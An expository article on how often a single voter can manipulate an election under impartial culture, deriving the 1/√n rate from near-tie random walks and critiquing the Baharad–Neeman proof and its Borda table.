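# The 1/√n bound on a single voter's chance of manipulating an election under impartial culture

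## The question and the model of voters

In voting theory, a voter manipulates an election by reporting a false ranking of the candidates and thereby getting a winner he or she truly prefers, while the other ballots stay the same. Nearly every voting rule can be manipulated in some elections, and since the 1970s researchers have studied mathematically how often this is possible. For many standard rules, if voters' rankings are independent and uniformly random, the chance that a single voter can manipulate is at most a constant times 1/√n, where n is the number of voters.

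Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give about the smallest possible example of manipulation. Three voters choose among candidates a, b and c by plurality, so the candidate with the most first places wins, and ties go to the candidate who comes first alphabetically. Voter 1 ranks a first, voter 2 ranks b first, and voter 3 prefers c to b and b to a. If all three vote honestly, each candidate has one first place and the tie-break elects a, whom voter 3 likes least. If voter 3 instead ranks b first, b wins by two votes to one, which voter 3 prefers to a winning.

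"Manipulation" is a technical term here, as it is for Conitzer and Walsh, and implies no blame. They acknowledge that some writers think it shouldn't worry supporters of democracy. Their own concerns are mostly practical. A candidate whom most voters like can lose because everyone expects that candidate to lose, and nobody learns of the support afterwards because the ballots conceal it. Well-informed voters can also use their ballots more effectively than badly informed ones.

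### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem says

Replacing plurality with a cleverer rule does not remove the problem. A profile lists each voter's full ranking of the candidates, and voters may hold any ranking. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that if a rule picks exactly one winner from every profile, and at least three candidates each win in some profile, then either the rule is a dictatorship or some voter can manipulate it in at least one profile. In a dictatorship, one fixed voter always gets his or her favourite among the candidates who can win.

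The theorem needs the condition about three possible winners, although short statements of it sometimes leave the condition out, including the one at the start of Slinko's *How the Size of a Coalition Affects Its Chances*. Without it, majority vote between two candidates would be a counterexample, because it is not a dictatorship and no voter can ever gain by voting for the candidate he or she likes less. Conitzer and Walsh's version assumes more than necessary, namely that every candidate on the ballot can win. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, require only three possible winners, however many other names are on the ballot.

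Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, reached the result through game theory. He considered games whose outcomes have no payoffs attached, and asked which of them give every player a strategy that is best whatever the others do, for any preferences the players might have. Only trivial games have this property. A voting rule that nobody could manipulate would have it, because honest voting would always be everyone's best strategy. The theorem covers only rules that involve no chance.

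The theorem establishes only that at least one manipulable profile exists. Ten voters and three candidates can produce 6¹⁰ profiles, about 60 million, and the theorem applies equally to a rule with one manipulable profile and a rule with 30 million. Friedgut and colleagues note that rules very close to a dictatorship may have very few manipulable profiles, though no prominent voting rule is close to a dictatorship. Xia (2023), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, points to a weaker existence result. Unless a rule always elects the same candidate, one ballot changes the winner in at least one profile, but this does not imply that single ballots usually decide elections.

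Another response to the theorem is to restrict the rankings that voters may hold, for instance by supposing that everyone judges the candidates by their distance along a left–right line. One can also let chance help choose the winner, or look for rules under which working out a successful false ballot takes too much computation. Computational difficulty offers little protection against a single voter when the number of candidates, m, is small and fixed because, as Conitzer and Walsh observe, the voter has only m! ballots to try, which is six for three candidates. Any protection for these elections would have to come from opportunities to manipulate being rare.

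In 1975 Prasanta Pattanaik conjectured, as Slinko reports it, that the more people vote, the less room there is for any one of them to gain by voting strategically. Pattanaik explained in 1978 why this would matter. If strategic voting is very unlikely to succeed, he argued, the bare fact that it can happen is little cause for concern. The conjecture is false as a claim about every additional voter. Nitzan (1985), in *The vulnerability of point-voting schemes to preference variation and strategic manipulation*, found that adding voters to a small electorate can increase manipulation, which declines only once the number of voters, n, is large enough. Later work therefore treated the conjecture as a statement about large n.

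### Rules and random voters

Most of that work concerns scoring rules. A scoring rule gives each candidate points for their position on each ballot and elects the candidate with the most points. A higher position never earns fewer points than a lower one. Plurality gives one point for first place and nothing for the rest. The Borda rule gives m − 1 points for first place, m − 2 for second, and so on down to zero. Some fixed method breaks ties.

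Under Borda, a voter can manipulate while still ranking their favourite first. Suppose two voters rank b first, a second and c third, while a third voter ranks a first, b second and c third. Candidate b wins with 5 points to 4 for a and none for c. If the third voter instead reports a, c, b, then a and b have 4 points each, and an alphabetical tie-break elects a, even though a majority ranks b first. Borda knew of the problem, and Baharad and Neeman (2002) quote his reply in *The asymptotic strategyproofness of scoring and Condorcet consistent rules*: "My scheme is intended only for honest men."

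To calculate how often manipulable profiles occur, one must assign a probability to each profile, and the result depends on that choice. Friedgut and colleagues note in a footnote that, for any rule, one could make the chance of manipulation zero by putting all the probability on profiles that nobody can manipulate. The standard choice is impartial culture (IC), in which each voter independently holds each of the m! possible rankings with probability 1/m!. Every profile then has probability 1/(m!)ⁿ, so the chance that a random profile is manipulable equals the share of all profiles that are manipulable. Some papers therefore state the same result as a probability and others as a proportion. Critics have long called impartial culture unrealistic, but the 1/√n bound was first worked out in this model.

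The bound is stated in order notation. A probability p(n) is O(1/√n) if there is a constant C such that p(n) ≤ C/√n for all sufficiently large n. It is Θ(1/√n) if, in addition, p(n) ≥ c/√n for some positive constant c and all sufficiently large n. The constants may depend on the rule and on m, which stays fixed, but not on n. O(1/√n) gives only an upper bound, which halves when the number of voters quadruples, so even a rule that nobody could ever manipulate satisfies it. Θ(1/√n) means that the probability does fall at that rate.

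### Three probabilities that are easy to confuse

"The chance that a single voter can manipulate" can mean the chance that one voter named in advance, say voter 3, can manipulate, or the chance that at least one voter can. The second is the share of manipulable profiles, which is what most theorems in this literature are about.

Proofs often work with a different quantity, the share of unstable profiles. A profile is unstable if at least one voter is pivotal, meaning that the voter could change the winner by casting a different ballot while all other ballots stay the same, whether or not the voter would want to. Slinko credits the notion to Pazner and Wesley and to Peleg, who began the work on Pattanaik's conjecture in papers of the late 1970s. Nitzan measured instability and manipulability separately, calling them sensitivity to preference variation and vulnerability to strategic manipulation.

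The three numbers can be very different. With three voters and three candidates there are only 6³ = 216 profiles, so one can check them all for the plurality election described above, with ties broken alphabetically.

| Voters' true first choices | Profiles | Unstable | Manipulable by some voter | Manipulable by voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two the same, one different | 144 | 144 | 0 | 0 |
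| All different | 48 | 48 | 36 | 16 |
| Total | 216 | 192 (89%) | 36 (17%) | 16 (7%) |

Most of the difference comes from the middle row. When two voters favour one candidate and the third favours another, either of the two could make the other candidate win by switching, but both already have the winner they want. The third voter wants a different winner but cannot change the result. These profiles are therefore unstable, but no voter can gain from a false ballot.

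When all three first choices differ, a wins on the tie-break. The voter who ranks b first can elect c, and gains by doing so if he or she prefers c to a. Likewise, the voter who ranks c first can elect b. Each has the necessary second choice with probability one half, so at least one of them can manipulate in three quarters of the 48 profiles, or 36. Voter 3 can manipulate in 16 of the 48, because he or she ranks b or c first with probability two thirds and then has the necessary second choice with probability one half.

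The ordering in the bottom row holds for every rule and every n. If voter 3 can manipulate, then some voter can, and a voter who can manipulate can by definition change the winner. So

P(voter 3 can manipulate) ≤ P(some voter can manipulate) ≤ P(the profile is unstable).

An upper bound on the share of unstable profiles is therefore also an upper bound on the other two probabilities, and the classical papers mostly use this. In *How Large a Coalitional Should Be to Manipulate an Election?*, Slinko states the second inequality explicitly and then bounds only the share of unstable profiles. This is convenient because instability under a scoring rule depends on how close the candidates' totals are, so the proof doesn't have to consider which outcomes voters prefer.

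The argument works only for upper bounds. Proving that at least a certain share of profiles are unstable does not show that any of them are manipulable, as the 144 profiles in the middle row illustrate. Nor does a lower bound on the share of manipulable profiles translate directly into one for voter 3. If a rule treats all voters alike, the chance that some voter can manipulate is at most n times the chance for a named voter (here 36 is less than 3 × 16), but this allows the two to differ by a factor as large as n. How much they differ in a large electorate depends on how many voters are in a position to gain when the result is close.

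Friedgut and colleagues use a still smaller quantity called a voter's manipulation power, the chance that a given voter gains by submitting a ballot picked at random. In the three-voter election, whenever voter 3 can manipulate, exactly two of the six possible ballots give that voter a better result. Voter 3's manipulation power is therefore a third of the 7% chance that voter 3 can manipulate, or about 2.5%. For plurality in general, they bound this power by the share of profiles that any single voter can manipulate.

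These quantities are sometimes confused in published figures. Baharad and Neeman describe their table for the Borda rule as showing the proportion of profiles in which voters can manipulate, but its percentages measure how often the totals of one fixed pair of candidates are close. This counts profiles in which both candidates are far behind the leader, where a voter may have nothing to gain, and misses profiles in which some other pair is in contention. Their theorem about the rate does not depend on the table.

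### What "can manipulate" takes for granted

In all of these definitions, a voter "can" manipulate if some false ballot would give them a better result than an honest one, given what everyone else has submitted. To find that ballot on purpose, the voter would generally need to know the other ballots. Conitzer and Walsh call full knowledge "a strong assumption" and at best a rough approximation of the truth. Baharad and Neeman say that such knowledge is very rare in practice, and conclude that successful manipulation must be even less likely than their bound suggests. That seems right as long as the other voters are honest, because a false ballot can then succeed only where the profile is manipulable, whether the voter knew this or guessed.

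The model also assumes that the other voters vote honestly. In *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules*, Pritchard and Wilson describe the usual measure as the "logical possibility of manipulation" and add that it ignores counterthreats, since the remaining voters are naive and do not respond. The opening example shows how this can matter. Suppose voter 2's full ranking is b, c, a. Then voter 2, like voter 3, has an opportunity to manipulate, since a vote for c would elect c in place of a. Either voter succeeds by switching alone, but if both switch, voter 2 votes for c and voter 3 for b, the three-way tie returns, and the tie-break elects a, whom both rank last.

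Slinko and White (2008), in *Is It Ever Safe to Vote Strategically?*, studied a related danger, which arises because other voters with similar preferences may or may not make the same strategic move. They proved that if a rule chooses among at least three candidates, lets each of them win in some profile and is not a dictatorship, there are still occasions when a voter has an incentive to misreport and knows that he or she will be no worse off whatever the like-minded voters do. This is also an existence theorem, whereas the 1/√n bound concerns how often manipulation is possible in the simpler case where one voter considers a false ballot and all the others vote honestly.

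## Why near-ties give a rate of 1/√n

A single ballot can change the result only when the other ballots leave it very close. In the simplest case, there are two candidates, a and b, and one voter plus n others, where n is even. Each of the n others chooses between a and b by tossing a fair coin, which is impartial culture with m = 2. The last voter decides the election exactly when the others split n/2 to n/2.

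### The chance of a tie between two candidates

The n other voters can vote in 2ⁿ equally likely ways. The number of ways in which exactly n/2 of them choose a is the binomial coefficient C(n, n/2), which counts the ways of picking n/2 people out of n. So

P(tie) = C(n, n/2) / 2ⁿ = n! / [(n/2)! × (n/2)! × 2ⁿ].

With two other voters this is 2/4, or 50%. With four it is 6/16, or 37.5%, and with eight it is 70/256, or about 27.3%. For large n one can replace the factorials using Stirling's formula, k! ≈ √(2πk) × (k/e)ᵏ. The numerator becomes √(2πn) × (n/e)ⁿ and the denominator becomes πn × (n/e)ⁿ. The large powers cancel, which leaves

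P(tie) ≈ √(2πn) / (πn) = √(2/(πn)) ≈ 0.798/√n.

This approximation is about 3% too high at n = 8, and the error shrinks as n grows. The chance of a tie is about 8% for n = 100, 0.8% for n = 10,000 and 0.08% for n = 1,000,000. If n is odd, the others cannot tie. With a fixed tie-break rule, the last voter is then decisive when the candidate favoured by the rule is exactly one vote behind, which has approximately the same probability.

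The chance of a tie is larger than 1/n because an even split can happen in more ways than any other result. With 100 other voters, only one sequence of coin tosses gives candidate a zero votes, while about 10²⁹ sequences give a exactly 50. Many people would guess 1/n because only one of the 101 possible totals, from 0 to 100, is a tie, but that would be right only if all the totals were equally likely.

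### The score gap as a random walk

Each ballot counted moves a's lead over b up or down by one with equal probability, so the lead follows a random walk that starts at zero. Its mean stays at zero. Each step has variance 1, and the variances of independent steps add, so after n ballots the lead has variance n and standard deviation √n.

For 10,000 voters, the final lead has a standard deviation of 100 and lies between −100 and 100 about two thirds of the time. Only even leads are possible when n is even, so this range contains 101 possible leads. Those near the middle are almost equally likely, each with a probability of a bit under 1%. Zero is the most likely, at about 0.8%, which matches Stirling's formula. If the electorate grows to 40,000, the lead spreads over about twice as many values, but the last voter still matters at only one of them, so the chance of being decisive halves.

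The same square root appears with more candidates and other scoring rules. Under impartial culture, each candidate's total is an equal share of all the points plus an approximately normal fluctuation of order √n (Pritchard and Wilson, 2009, *Impartial-culture asymptotics*). One ballot can change the gap between two totals by at most a fixed number of points, however many people vote.

### Penrose, Banzhaf and voting power

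The tie calculation is older than the literature on manipulation. Lionel Penrose used it in 1946 to measure a voter's influence. According to Felsenthal and Machover's history of the subject, *Voting Power Measurement* (2004), he defined a voter's power as the amount by which the chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half, and stated that this equals half the chance that the other voters are tied.

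Let t be the chance that the other voters tie. If they tie, the voter's side wins. Otherwise, the voter cannot affect the result and agrees with the majority half the time. The chance of being on the winning side is therefore t + (1 − t)/2, or 1/2 + t/2.

Shortly after the founding of the United Nations, Penrose considered a world assembly in which each nation's delegate votes as the majority at home wishes. A citizen of a nation with N voters affects the assembly's decision only if the citizen's vote decides the national majority and the nation's vote decides the outcome in the assembly. The chance of the first is proportional to 1/√N, so all citizens have equal influence only if each nation's voting power in the assembly is proportional to √N. This is Penrose's square-root rule, under which a nation with 100 times as many voters as another should have ten times its power in the assembly.

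Felsenthal and Machover report that Penrose's work was largely forgotten and that several people later reinvented parts of it. One was the lawyer John Banzhaf, whose name became attached to the measure. His *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (1968) applied the calculation to the Electoral College. New York had about 74 times Alaska's population. Under coin-toss voting, a New Yorker therefore had about a ninth of an Alaskan's chance of deciding how her own state's electoral votes went, rather than 1/74, because the chance falls with the square root of the population and the square root of 74 is between 8 and 9. New York also cast 43 electoral votes to Alaska's 3, and when Banzhaf combined the two effects, a New Yorker had almost twice an Alaskan's chance of affecting the result of the presidential election.

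Penrose and Banzhaf treated a decisive vote as a share of influence that each citizen ought to have. With only two candidates, a decisive voter has no reason to vote dishonestly, so calculating the chance of manipulation requires a third candidate.

### Three candidates under plurality

In a plurality election, a voter who ranks x first, y second and z third votes honestly by voting for x. If x wins, the voter has nothing to gain by voting differently. If y wins, the voter would prefer only x, and no other ballot helps x more than the honest one. The voter can therefore gain from a false ballot only when z would otherwise win, and only by voting for y.

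How close y must be to z depends on the tie-break. Suppose there are 99 other voters and ties between y and z go to z. If the others give x 31 votes and y and z 34 each, an honest vote for x leaves y and z tied and elects z, while a vote for y elects y by 35 to 34. If y were one vote behind, a vote for y would only produce a tie, which z would win. If ties go to y instead, y must be exactly one vote behind. If the others give x 30 votes, y 34 and z 35, an honest vote elects z, while a vote for y produces a tie that y wins. Under either tie-break, exactly one value of the gap between y and z gives the voter an opportunity to manipulate.

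The probability of that value comes from another random walk. Each of the other voters ranks x, y or z first with probability one third each, and so changes y's lead over z by 0, +1 or −1. The average step is zero and its variance is 2/3, so after n voters the lead has standard deviation √(2n/3), or about 0.816√n. (The difference between n and n − 1 other voters doesn't matter at this level of approximation.) Because steps of zero are possible, the lead can be any whole number near zero, odd or even. The probability of each such value is therefore approximately the height of the normal curve at its centre:

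P(y and z tie) ≈ 1/√(2π × 2n/3) = √(3/(4πn)) ≈ 0.489/√n.

A lead of −1 has almost the same probability as a lead of 0 when n is large, so the tie-break does not affect this constant.

The other requirement is that x trails. If y and z have k votes each, x has the remaining n − 2k, which is fewer than k exactly when k is more than n/3. In a large electorate, two tied candidates are about equally likely to be above or below their expected share of n/3, so x trails in about half of the ties. This gives

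P(a named voter can manipulate) ≈ ½ × √(3/(4πn)) ≈ 0.244/√n.

All six rankings give the same answer by symmetry, so it holds for a named voter whose ranking is itself random.

### From one named voter to the share of manipulable profiles

To find the chance that at least one voter can manipulate, consider the six ordered pairs of a leader and a runner-up. For each pair, the profile is manipulable if the gap between the two has the one value at which a single extra vote elects the runner-up, the third candidate trails, and at least one voter ranks the third candidate first, the runner-up second and the leader last. About a sixth of the electorate holds that ranking, so in a large election the last condition almost never fails. Each ordered pair therefore contributes about 0.244/√n, and adding the six gives

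P(some voter can manipulate) ≈ 6 × 0.244/√n ≈ 1.466/√n.

Adding the probabilities of the six events works only if the events rarely happen together. Two of them can overlap only when all three candidates are within about a vote of one another, which is much less likely than a close contest between two. Xia proved in *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* (2020) that, for scoring rules with whole-number points, the chance of an exact tie among k candidates under impartial culture is of order 1/n^((k−1)/2) whenever the number of voters allows such a tie. Two-way ties are thus of order 1/√n and three-way ties of order 1/n. In a plurality election with 9,999 voters, two given candidates tie about 0.5% of the time, while all three tie about 0.008% of the time.

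| Voters | Two candidates: the others tie | Three-candidate plurality: a named voter can manipulate | Three-candidate plurality: some voter can manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.0% | 2.4% | 14.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.80% | 0.24% | 1.47% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.080% | 0.024% | 0.147% |

In the last two columns, the probability that some voter can manipulate is only six times the probability that a named voter can, however large the electorate, because when one voter can manipulate, many others can too. With 10,000 voters, nobody can manipulate in about 98.5% of elections. In the other 1.5%, every voter with the profitable ranking can, which is about one voter in six, or 1,700 people. A voter named in advance has that ranking with probability one sixth, so their chance of being able to manipulate is one sixth of 1.47%, or about 0.24%.

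These formulas are approximations for large electorates. They are already fairly close for 100 voters with ties broken alphabetically, where an exact calculation gives a 13.9% chance that some voter can manipulate and a 2.2% chance that a named voter can. They are useless for three voters, where 1.466/√3 is about 85% but a full count of the 216 profiles gives 17%. In an electorate that small, three-way ties are common and there may be no voter with the ranking needed to manipulate.

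The same method gives the share of unstable profiles, those with at least one pivotal voter. A supporter of the leader who switches to the runner-up changes the gap between them by two votes, while a supporter of the third candidate who switches to the runner-up changes it by only one. Instability therefore occurs at twice as many values of the gap, and its probability is about 2.93/√n. So in a large three-candidate plurality election, about half of all unstable profiles are manipulable, compared with 36 of the 192 unstable profiles when there are three voters. A proof that bounds instability instead of manipulation gives the right rate here but overstates the constant by a factor of two.

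In the three-candidate calculation, the probability divided by 1/√n converges to a positive constant, so 1/√n is the actual rate for plurality. *On asymptotic strategy-proofness of the plurality and the run-off rules* (Slinko, 2002) proves that, for plurality with any number of candidates, the share of manipulable profiles lies between two positive constants times 1/√n.

### Where the calculation needs independent and evenly split voters

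Under impartial culture, the steps of the random walk have mean zero and are independent. The derivation used both facts, relying on independence to add the variances of the steps.

If support is uneven, the first of these fails. Suppose there are two candidates and each voter independently chooses candidate a with probability 0.51. The lead still has a standard deviation of about √n, but its mean is now 0.02n instead of zero. With 10,000 voters, the mean lead is 200 votes, or two standard deviations, and a tie is about seven times less likely than with even support. With a million voters, the mean lead is 20,000 votes, or twenty standard deviations, and the chance of a tie is about 10⁻⁹⁰.

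With three candidates, only the two front-runners need to be level. If y and z each have 40% support and x has 20%, x almost always trails in a large electorate. A voter who ranks x, y, z can then manipulate with probability about 0.446/√n, nearly twice the figure under impartial culture.

Voters who are each equally likely to say yes or no do not necessarily vote independently, so independence is a separate assumption. In *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond*, Kirsch imagines voters who decide yes or no for their own reasons, while the proposals put to them are random. A proposal and its opposite are equally likely, so each voter says yes half the time. The voters may still tend to agree, for example because a church or a dominant newspaper influences all of them.

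In the random walk, a yes counts as +1 and a no as −1. If the votes of any two voters have covariance c, the variance of the lead is n + n(n − 1)c. For independent voters, c is zero and the variance is n. For any fixed positive c, however small, the second term eventually dominates, and the standard deviation grows in proportion to n instead of √n.

*Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) mentions a simple model of this kind, in which everyone votes for party A with the same probability p, but p is uncertain, with mean 0.50 and standard deviation 0.05, so c is 0.01. With 10,000 voters, the standard deviation of the lead is then about 1,000 votes instead of 100, and the chance of a tie falls from 0.8% to about 0.08%. With a million voters, ties are about 100 times rarer than under independence.

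Gelman and colleagues also give a formula that covers both cases. For large n, the chance that one vote is decisive is approximately the probability density of A's vote share at one half, divided by n. Under independent coin tosses, the vote share concentrates around one half as n grows, so its density there increases in proportion to √n and the chance of a decisive vote falls in proportion to 1/√n. When p is uncertain, the vote share keeps a spread of about five percentage points however many people vote, so its density at one half levels off and the chance falls in proportion to 1/n. In the extreme case where p is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, all n + 1 possible totals for A have the same probability, so the guess of 1 in 101 for 100 voters is correct.

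Weaker forms of dependence do not change the 1/√n rate. Baharad and Neeman allow neighbouring voters to have similar preferences, provided that the correlation falls fast enough with distance. Each voter is then substantially correlated with only a few others, so the covariances add up to a multiple of n, which changes the constant but not the rate. Kirsch also considers voters who are inclined to vote as the majority does. If the inclination is weak, the expected margin still grows like √n, but above a threshold it grows in proportion to n.

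## The proofs for scoring rules

The calculation for plurality covered only three candidates and relied on approximations. A general theorem about scoring rules has to hold for any list of points and any fixed number of candidates, m, and has to bound the error in the approximations. The published proofs all use the fact that one ballot can overcome only a small score gap, and they differ in how they bound the chance of such a gap.

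### The first limit theorems

Elisha Pazner and Eugene Wesley proved that under plurality the share of manipulable profiles tends to zero as the number of voters, n, grows. They first studied infinite electorates, in a 1974 working paper on whether a rule that nobody can manipulate is possible with infinitely many voters. They then wrote a second working paper, *A Limit Theorem on the Cheatproofness of the Plurality Rule*, and returned to plurality in *Cheatproofness Properties of the Plurality Rule in Large Societies* (Pazner and Wesley 1975), which appeared in a journal in 1978. "Cheatproof" was their word for what most authors now call strategy-proof.

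Peleg (1979), in *A note on manipulability of large voting schemes*, extended this to every "representable positionalist" voting system. "Representable" is Peter Gärdenfors's term for a system in which each ballot gives every candidate a number, a higher place never earns a smaller number, and the candidate with the largest sum wins. A representable system is "positionalist" if the number depends only on the candidate's place on the ballot. With a fixed tie-break, these systems are the scoring rules.

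Two papers by Slinko differ on whether Peleg also found the 1/√n rate. *How Large a Coalitional Should Be to Manipulate an Election?* (2004) lists Peleg among those who showed that the chance of manipulation is O(1/√n). The later *How the Size of a Coalition Affects Its Chances* instead credits Peleg with proving that, when k grows more slowly than √n, the chance that some group of k voters can change the winner by changing their ballots together tends to zero. The second description is more specific and fits Peleg's own abstract, which reports "asymptotic nonmanipulability" but gives no rate. The later paper also credits Pazner and Wesley only with convergence to zero.

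Convergence to zero is a weaker result than the 1/√n bound, even when it covers groups. Suppose a single voter's chance fell like 1/log n, and the chance for a group of k voters was 1/log n or k/√n, whichever is larger. The chance would still vanish for every group of smaller order than √n, as the theorem requires. But with a million voters, 1/log n is about 7%, while 1/√n is 0.1%.

Explicit rates came about twenty years later. Slinko submitted the paper on plurality and the run-off rule to a journal in February 2000. *On Asymptotic Strategy-Proofness of Classical Social Choice Rules* (Slinko 2000), a report dated that October, gave the bound O(1/√n) for a wider class of rules. Baharad and Neeman published their proof for scoring rules in 2002.

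### Baharad and Neeman's argument

Baharad and Neeman use the random walk from the plurality calculation, but allow each position in a ranking to be worth any number of points. For two candidates a and b, let Xᵢ be the points voter i gives a minus the points voter i gives b. Then G = X₁ + … + Xₙ is a's final score minus b's. Let w be the points for first place minus the points for last.

Under impartial culture, each ranking and the same ranking with a and b swapped are equally likely. The swap turns Xᵢ into −Xᵢ, so each Xᵢ has mean zero, and so does G.

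The next step is the variance. If voters are independent, the variance of G is nσ², where σ² is the variance of a single Xᵢ. If they are correlated, Baharad and Neeman add the covariances:

σ² = Var(X₁) + 2 × [Cov(X₁, X₂) + Cov(X₁, X₃) + …].

If this sum is finite, the variance of G is approximately nσ² for large n. By the central limit theorem, G/√n is then approximately normal with mean zero and variance σ².

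Suppose a wins and a voter who prefers b wants to elect b. The voter's honest ballot already gives b at least as many points as a, and a false ballot can give b an advantage of at most w, by ranking b first and a last. The voter can therefore shift the gap G by at most w, so manipulation in favour of b is possible only if 0 ≤ G ≤ w. For a group of k such voters, the condition is 0 ≤ G ≤ kw.

The normal curve for G has height at most 1/(σ√(2πn)), and the interval from 0 to kw has length kw. Multiplying them gives

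P(0 ≤ G ≤ kw) ≲ kw / (σ√(2πn)),

which is a constant times 1/√n for any fixed k. (The original formula has n + k in place of n, because it counts the group separately from the other n voters.)

The condition on G is the same whichever voter manipulates, so the argument bounds the chance that at least one voter can manipulate, without multiplying by n. It covers only one ordered pair of candidates, a leader and a replacement, so the proof must still add the probabilities for all m(m − 1) such pairs. Baharad and Neeman omit this step, but it affects only the constant.

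### Why the central limit theorem is not enough

The proof has a more serious gap. The central limit theorem gives the limiting probability that G/√n lies in a fixed interval, such as 0 to 0.1. The interval in the proof is 0 to w for G, or 0 to w/√n for G/√n. This interval shrinks as n grows, and the theorem does not determine how fast its probability falls.

The central limit theorem does imply that the probability tends to zero. For any ε > 0, the interval from 0 to w eventually lies inside the interval from 0 to ε√n. The probability of the larger interval tends to the area of a strip under the normal curve, which can be made as small as we like by choosing a small ε. The same reasoning works for groups of k voters if k grows more slowly than √n. So the theorem by itself yields a result like Peleg's, but not the 1/√n rate.

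For independent voters, the Berry–Esseen theorem supplies it. This theorem bounds the error in the normal approximation at every n. The true probability that G is below any given value differs from the normal one by at most

Cρ / (σ³√n),

where ρ is the mean of |Xᵢ|³ and C is a universal constant smaller than one half. The probability that G lies in an interval involves two such errors, one at each end. Adding them to the area under the normal curve gives

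P(0 ≤ G ≤ w) ≤ [w/(σ√(2π)) + 2Cρ/σ³] × 1/√n.

The errors are of the same order as the main term, so they increase the constant but don't change the 1/√n rate. This completes the proof for every scoring rule under impartial culture, including plurality and rules with fractional points.

Under the Borda rule with three candidates, a voter gives candidate a two points more than candidate b with probability 1/6, one point more with probability 1/3, one point less with probability 1/3 and two points less with probability 1/6. The variance of this difference is therefore 4 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 2. With w = 2, the area under the normal curve is at most 2/√(4πn), or about 0.564/√n. Adding the Berry–Esseen correction guarantees only that the true probability is below 1.75/√n.

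The true value lies between these two numbers, and a local limit theorem gives it. Theorems of this kind estimate the probability of each single value of a sum, not of an interval. For a sum of independent whole-number steps like these, the probability of any fixed value near zero is approximately the height of the normal curve there, which is 1/√(4πn), or 0.282/√n. The gap can be 0, 1 or 2, so

P(0 ≤ G ≤ 2) ≈ 3 × 0.282/√n ≈ 0.846/√n.

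The integral gives 0.564/√n because the interval from 0 to 2 has length two but contains three whole numbers, so the last line of Baharad and Neeman's proof is not an upper bound on the probability, even for large n. Integrating from −0.5 to 2.5 would approximate the three values correctly.

### Correlated voters

Baharad and Neeman allow correlation between neighbouring voters, an assumption they take from earlier work by Lehrer and Neeman on contributions to public goods. The voters stand in a line, and each is still equally likely to hold any ranking.

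Two conditions limit the correlation between voters. The first is ergodicity, which means roughly that averages over an endless line of voters are the same in every random draw. To state the second, let pᵢ be the number of places by which voter i ranks a above b, negative if b is higher, and let vᵢ be the variance of the best prediction of pᵢ from p₁. The sum √v₂ + √v₃ + … must be finite, so voter 1's ranking must quickly become uninformative about voters further down the line. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the covariance of p₁ and pᵢ is at most √Var(p₁) × √vᵢ, so the covariances also have a finite sum.

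One of their examples is a sequence of random numbers, each with variance 4/3, in which the covariance between two terms halves with each extra step between them. The long-run variance per term is 4/3 + 2 × (2/3 + 1/3 + 1/6 + …) = 4, three times what it would be without correlation. If voters' contributions to the score gap behaved like this, the gap's standard deviation would be √3 times as large, and a close result would be about 42% less likely.

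Positive correlation therefore reduces the constant, and negative correlation increases it. In extreme cases of negative correlation the theorem fails, because the stated conditions allow σ² to be zero. One example is the Borda rule with three candidates, where paired neighbours hold opposite rankings. A coin toss determines the pairs, so that all positions in the line are treated alike. If the coin lands heads, the pairs are voters 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on. If it lands tails, voter 1 is unpaired and the pairs are 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. The first member of each pair draws a ranking at random, and the second holds the reverse.

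Each voter is still equally likely to hold any of the six rankings, and voters who are not neighbours are uncorrelated. Neighbours form a pair half the time, so the covariance of their contributions is −1, and σ² = 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0. If n is even and the coin lands heads, every pair gives each candidate two points in total, so all three candidates tie at n points and an alphabetical tie-break elects a. A voter who ranks c first, b second and a last can then report b, c, a, which raises b to n + 1 points and elects b. In a large electorate some voter almost certainly has that ranking. The chance that the profile is manipulable therefore stays at one half or more for even n, however large.

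The proposition also needs to assume σ² > 0. Even then, a normal limit proves only that the chance of manipulation tends to zero. Proving the 1/√n rate for correlated voters would require a Berry–Esseen theorem or local limit theorem for dependent variables, and such theorems need stronger conditions. The rate is still plausible for well-behaved local correlation.

The conditions have two smaller problems. First, they restrict how one voter's ranking depends on another's, whereas central limit theorems for dependent sequences usually restrict how a later term depends on all the earlier terms together. Restricting pairs is not enough in general, because the central limit theorem fails for some stationary sequences in which any two terms are independent. Second, the conditions concern differences in position, which are the same as differences in points only for the Borda rule. For other rules,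 one has to impose the conditions on the points directly.

Baharad and Neeman also suspected that their model might include impartial anonymous culture (IAC), in which every possible count of voters per ranking is equally likely. They couldn't verify that IAC is ergodic, and it isn't. One can generate IAC by drawing each voter's ranking from an urn that starts with one ball per ranking, and returning each ball with another for the same ranking. With three candidates, every later voter shares the first voter's ranking with probability 2/7 instead of 1/6, so the correlation doesn't fade with distance. The covariances therefore have an infinite sum, and the long-run share of each ranking depends on the early draws.

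### The figures for the Borda rule

To show how the bound behaves in small electorates, Baharad and Neeman print a table for the Borda rule. They take one voter and n others, and calculate the chance that the others leave a level with b, or behind b by at most m − 1 points. With three candidates, one can find it by expanding

(x⁻² + 2x⁻¹ + 2x + x²)ⁿ

and adding the coefficients of x⁻², x⁻¹ and x⁰. Each power of x stands for a possible score gap, and its coefficient counts the profiles that produce it. Dividing by 6ⁿ turns the count into a probability.

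The printed percentages do not match this formula. For n = 6, the three coefficients are 4,440, 4,920 and 5,380. They add up to 14,740 of the 46,656 profiles, or 31.6%, but the table has 22.5%.

| Other voters (n) | Printed by Baharad and Neeman | Their formula, recalculated | 0.564/√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 22.5% | 31.6% | 23.0% |
| 10 | 16.5% | 25.3% | 17.8% |
| 30 | 10.1% | 15.1% | 10.3% |
| 50 | 7.9% | 11.8% | 8.0% |

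Baharad and Neeman say their numbers come from a computer algebra program. They are much closer to the integral than to the sum of coefficients, so perhaps the program evaluated the normal approximation. At n = 6, the table has 25.1% for four candidates and 27.0% for five.

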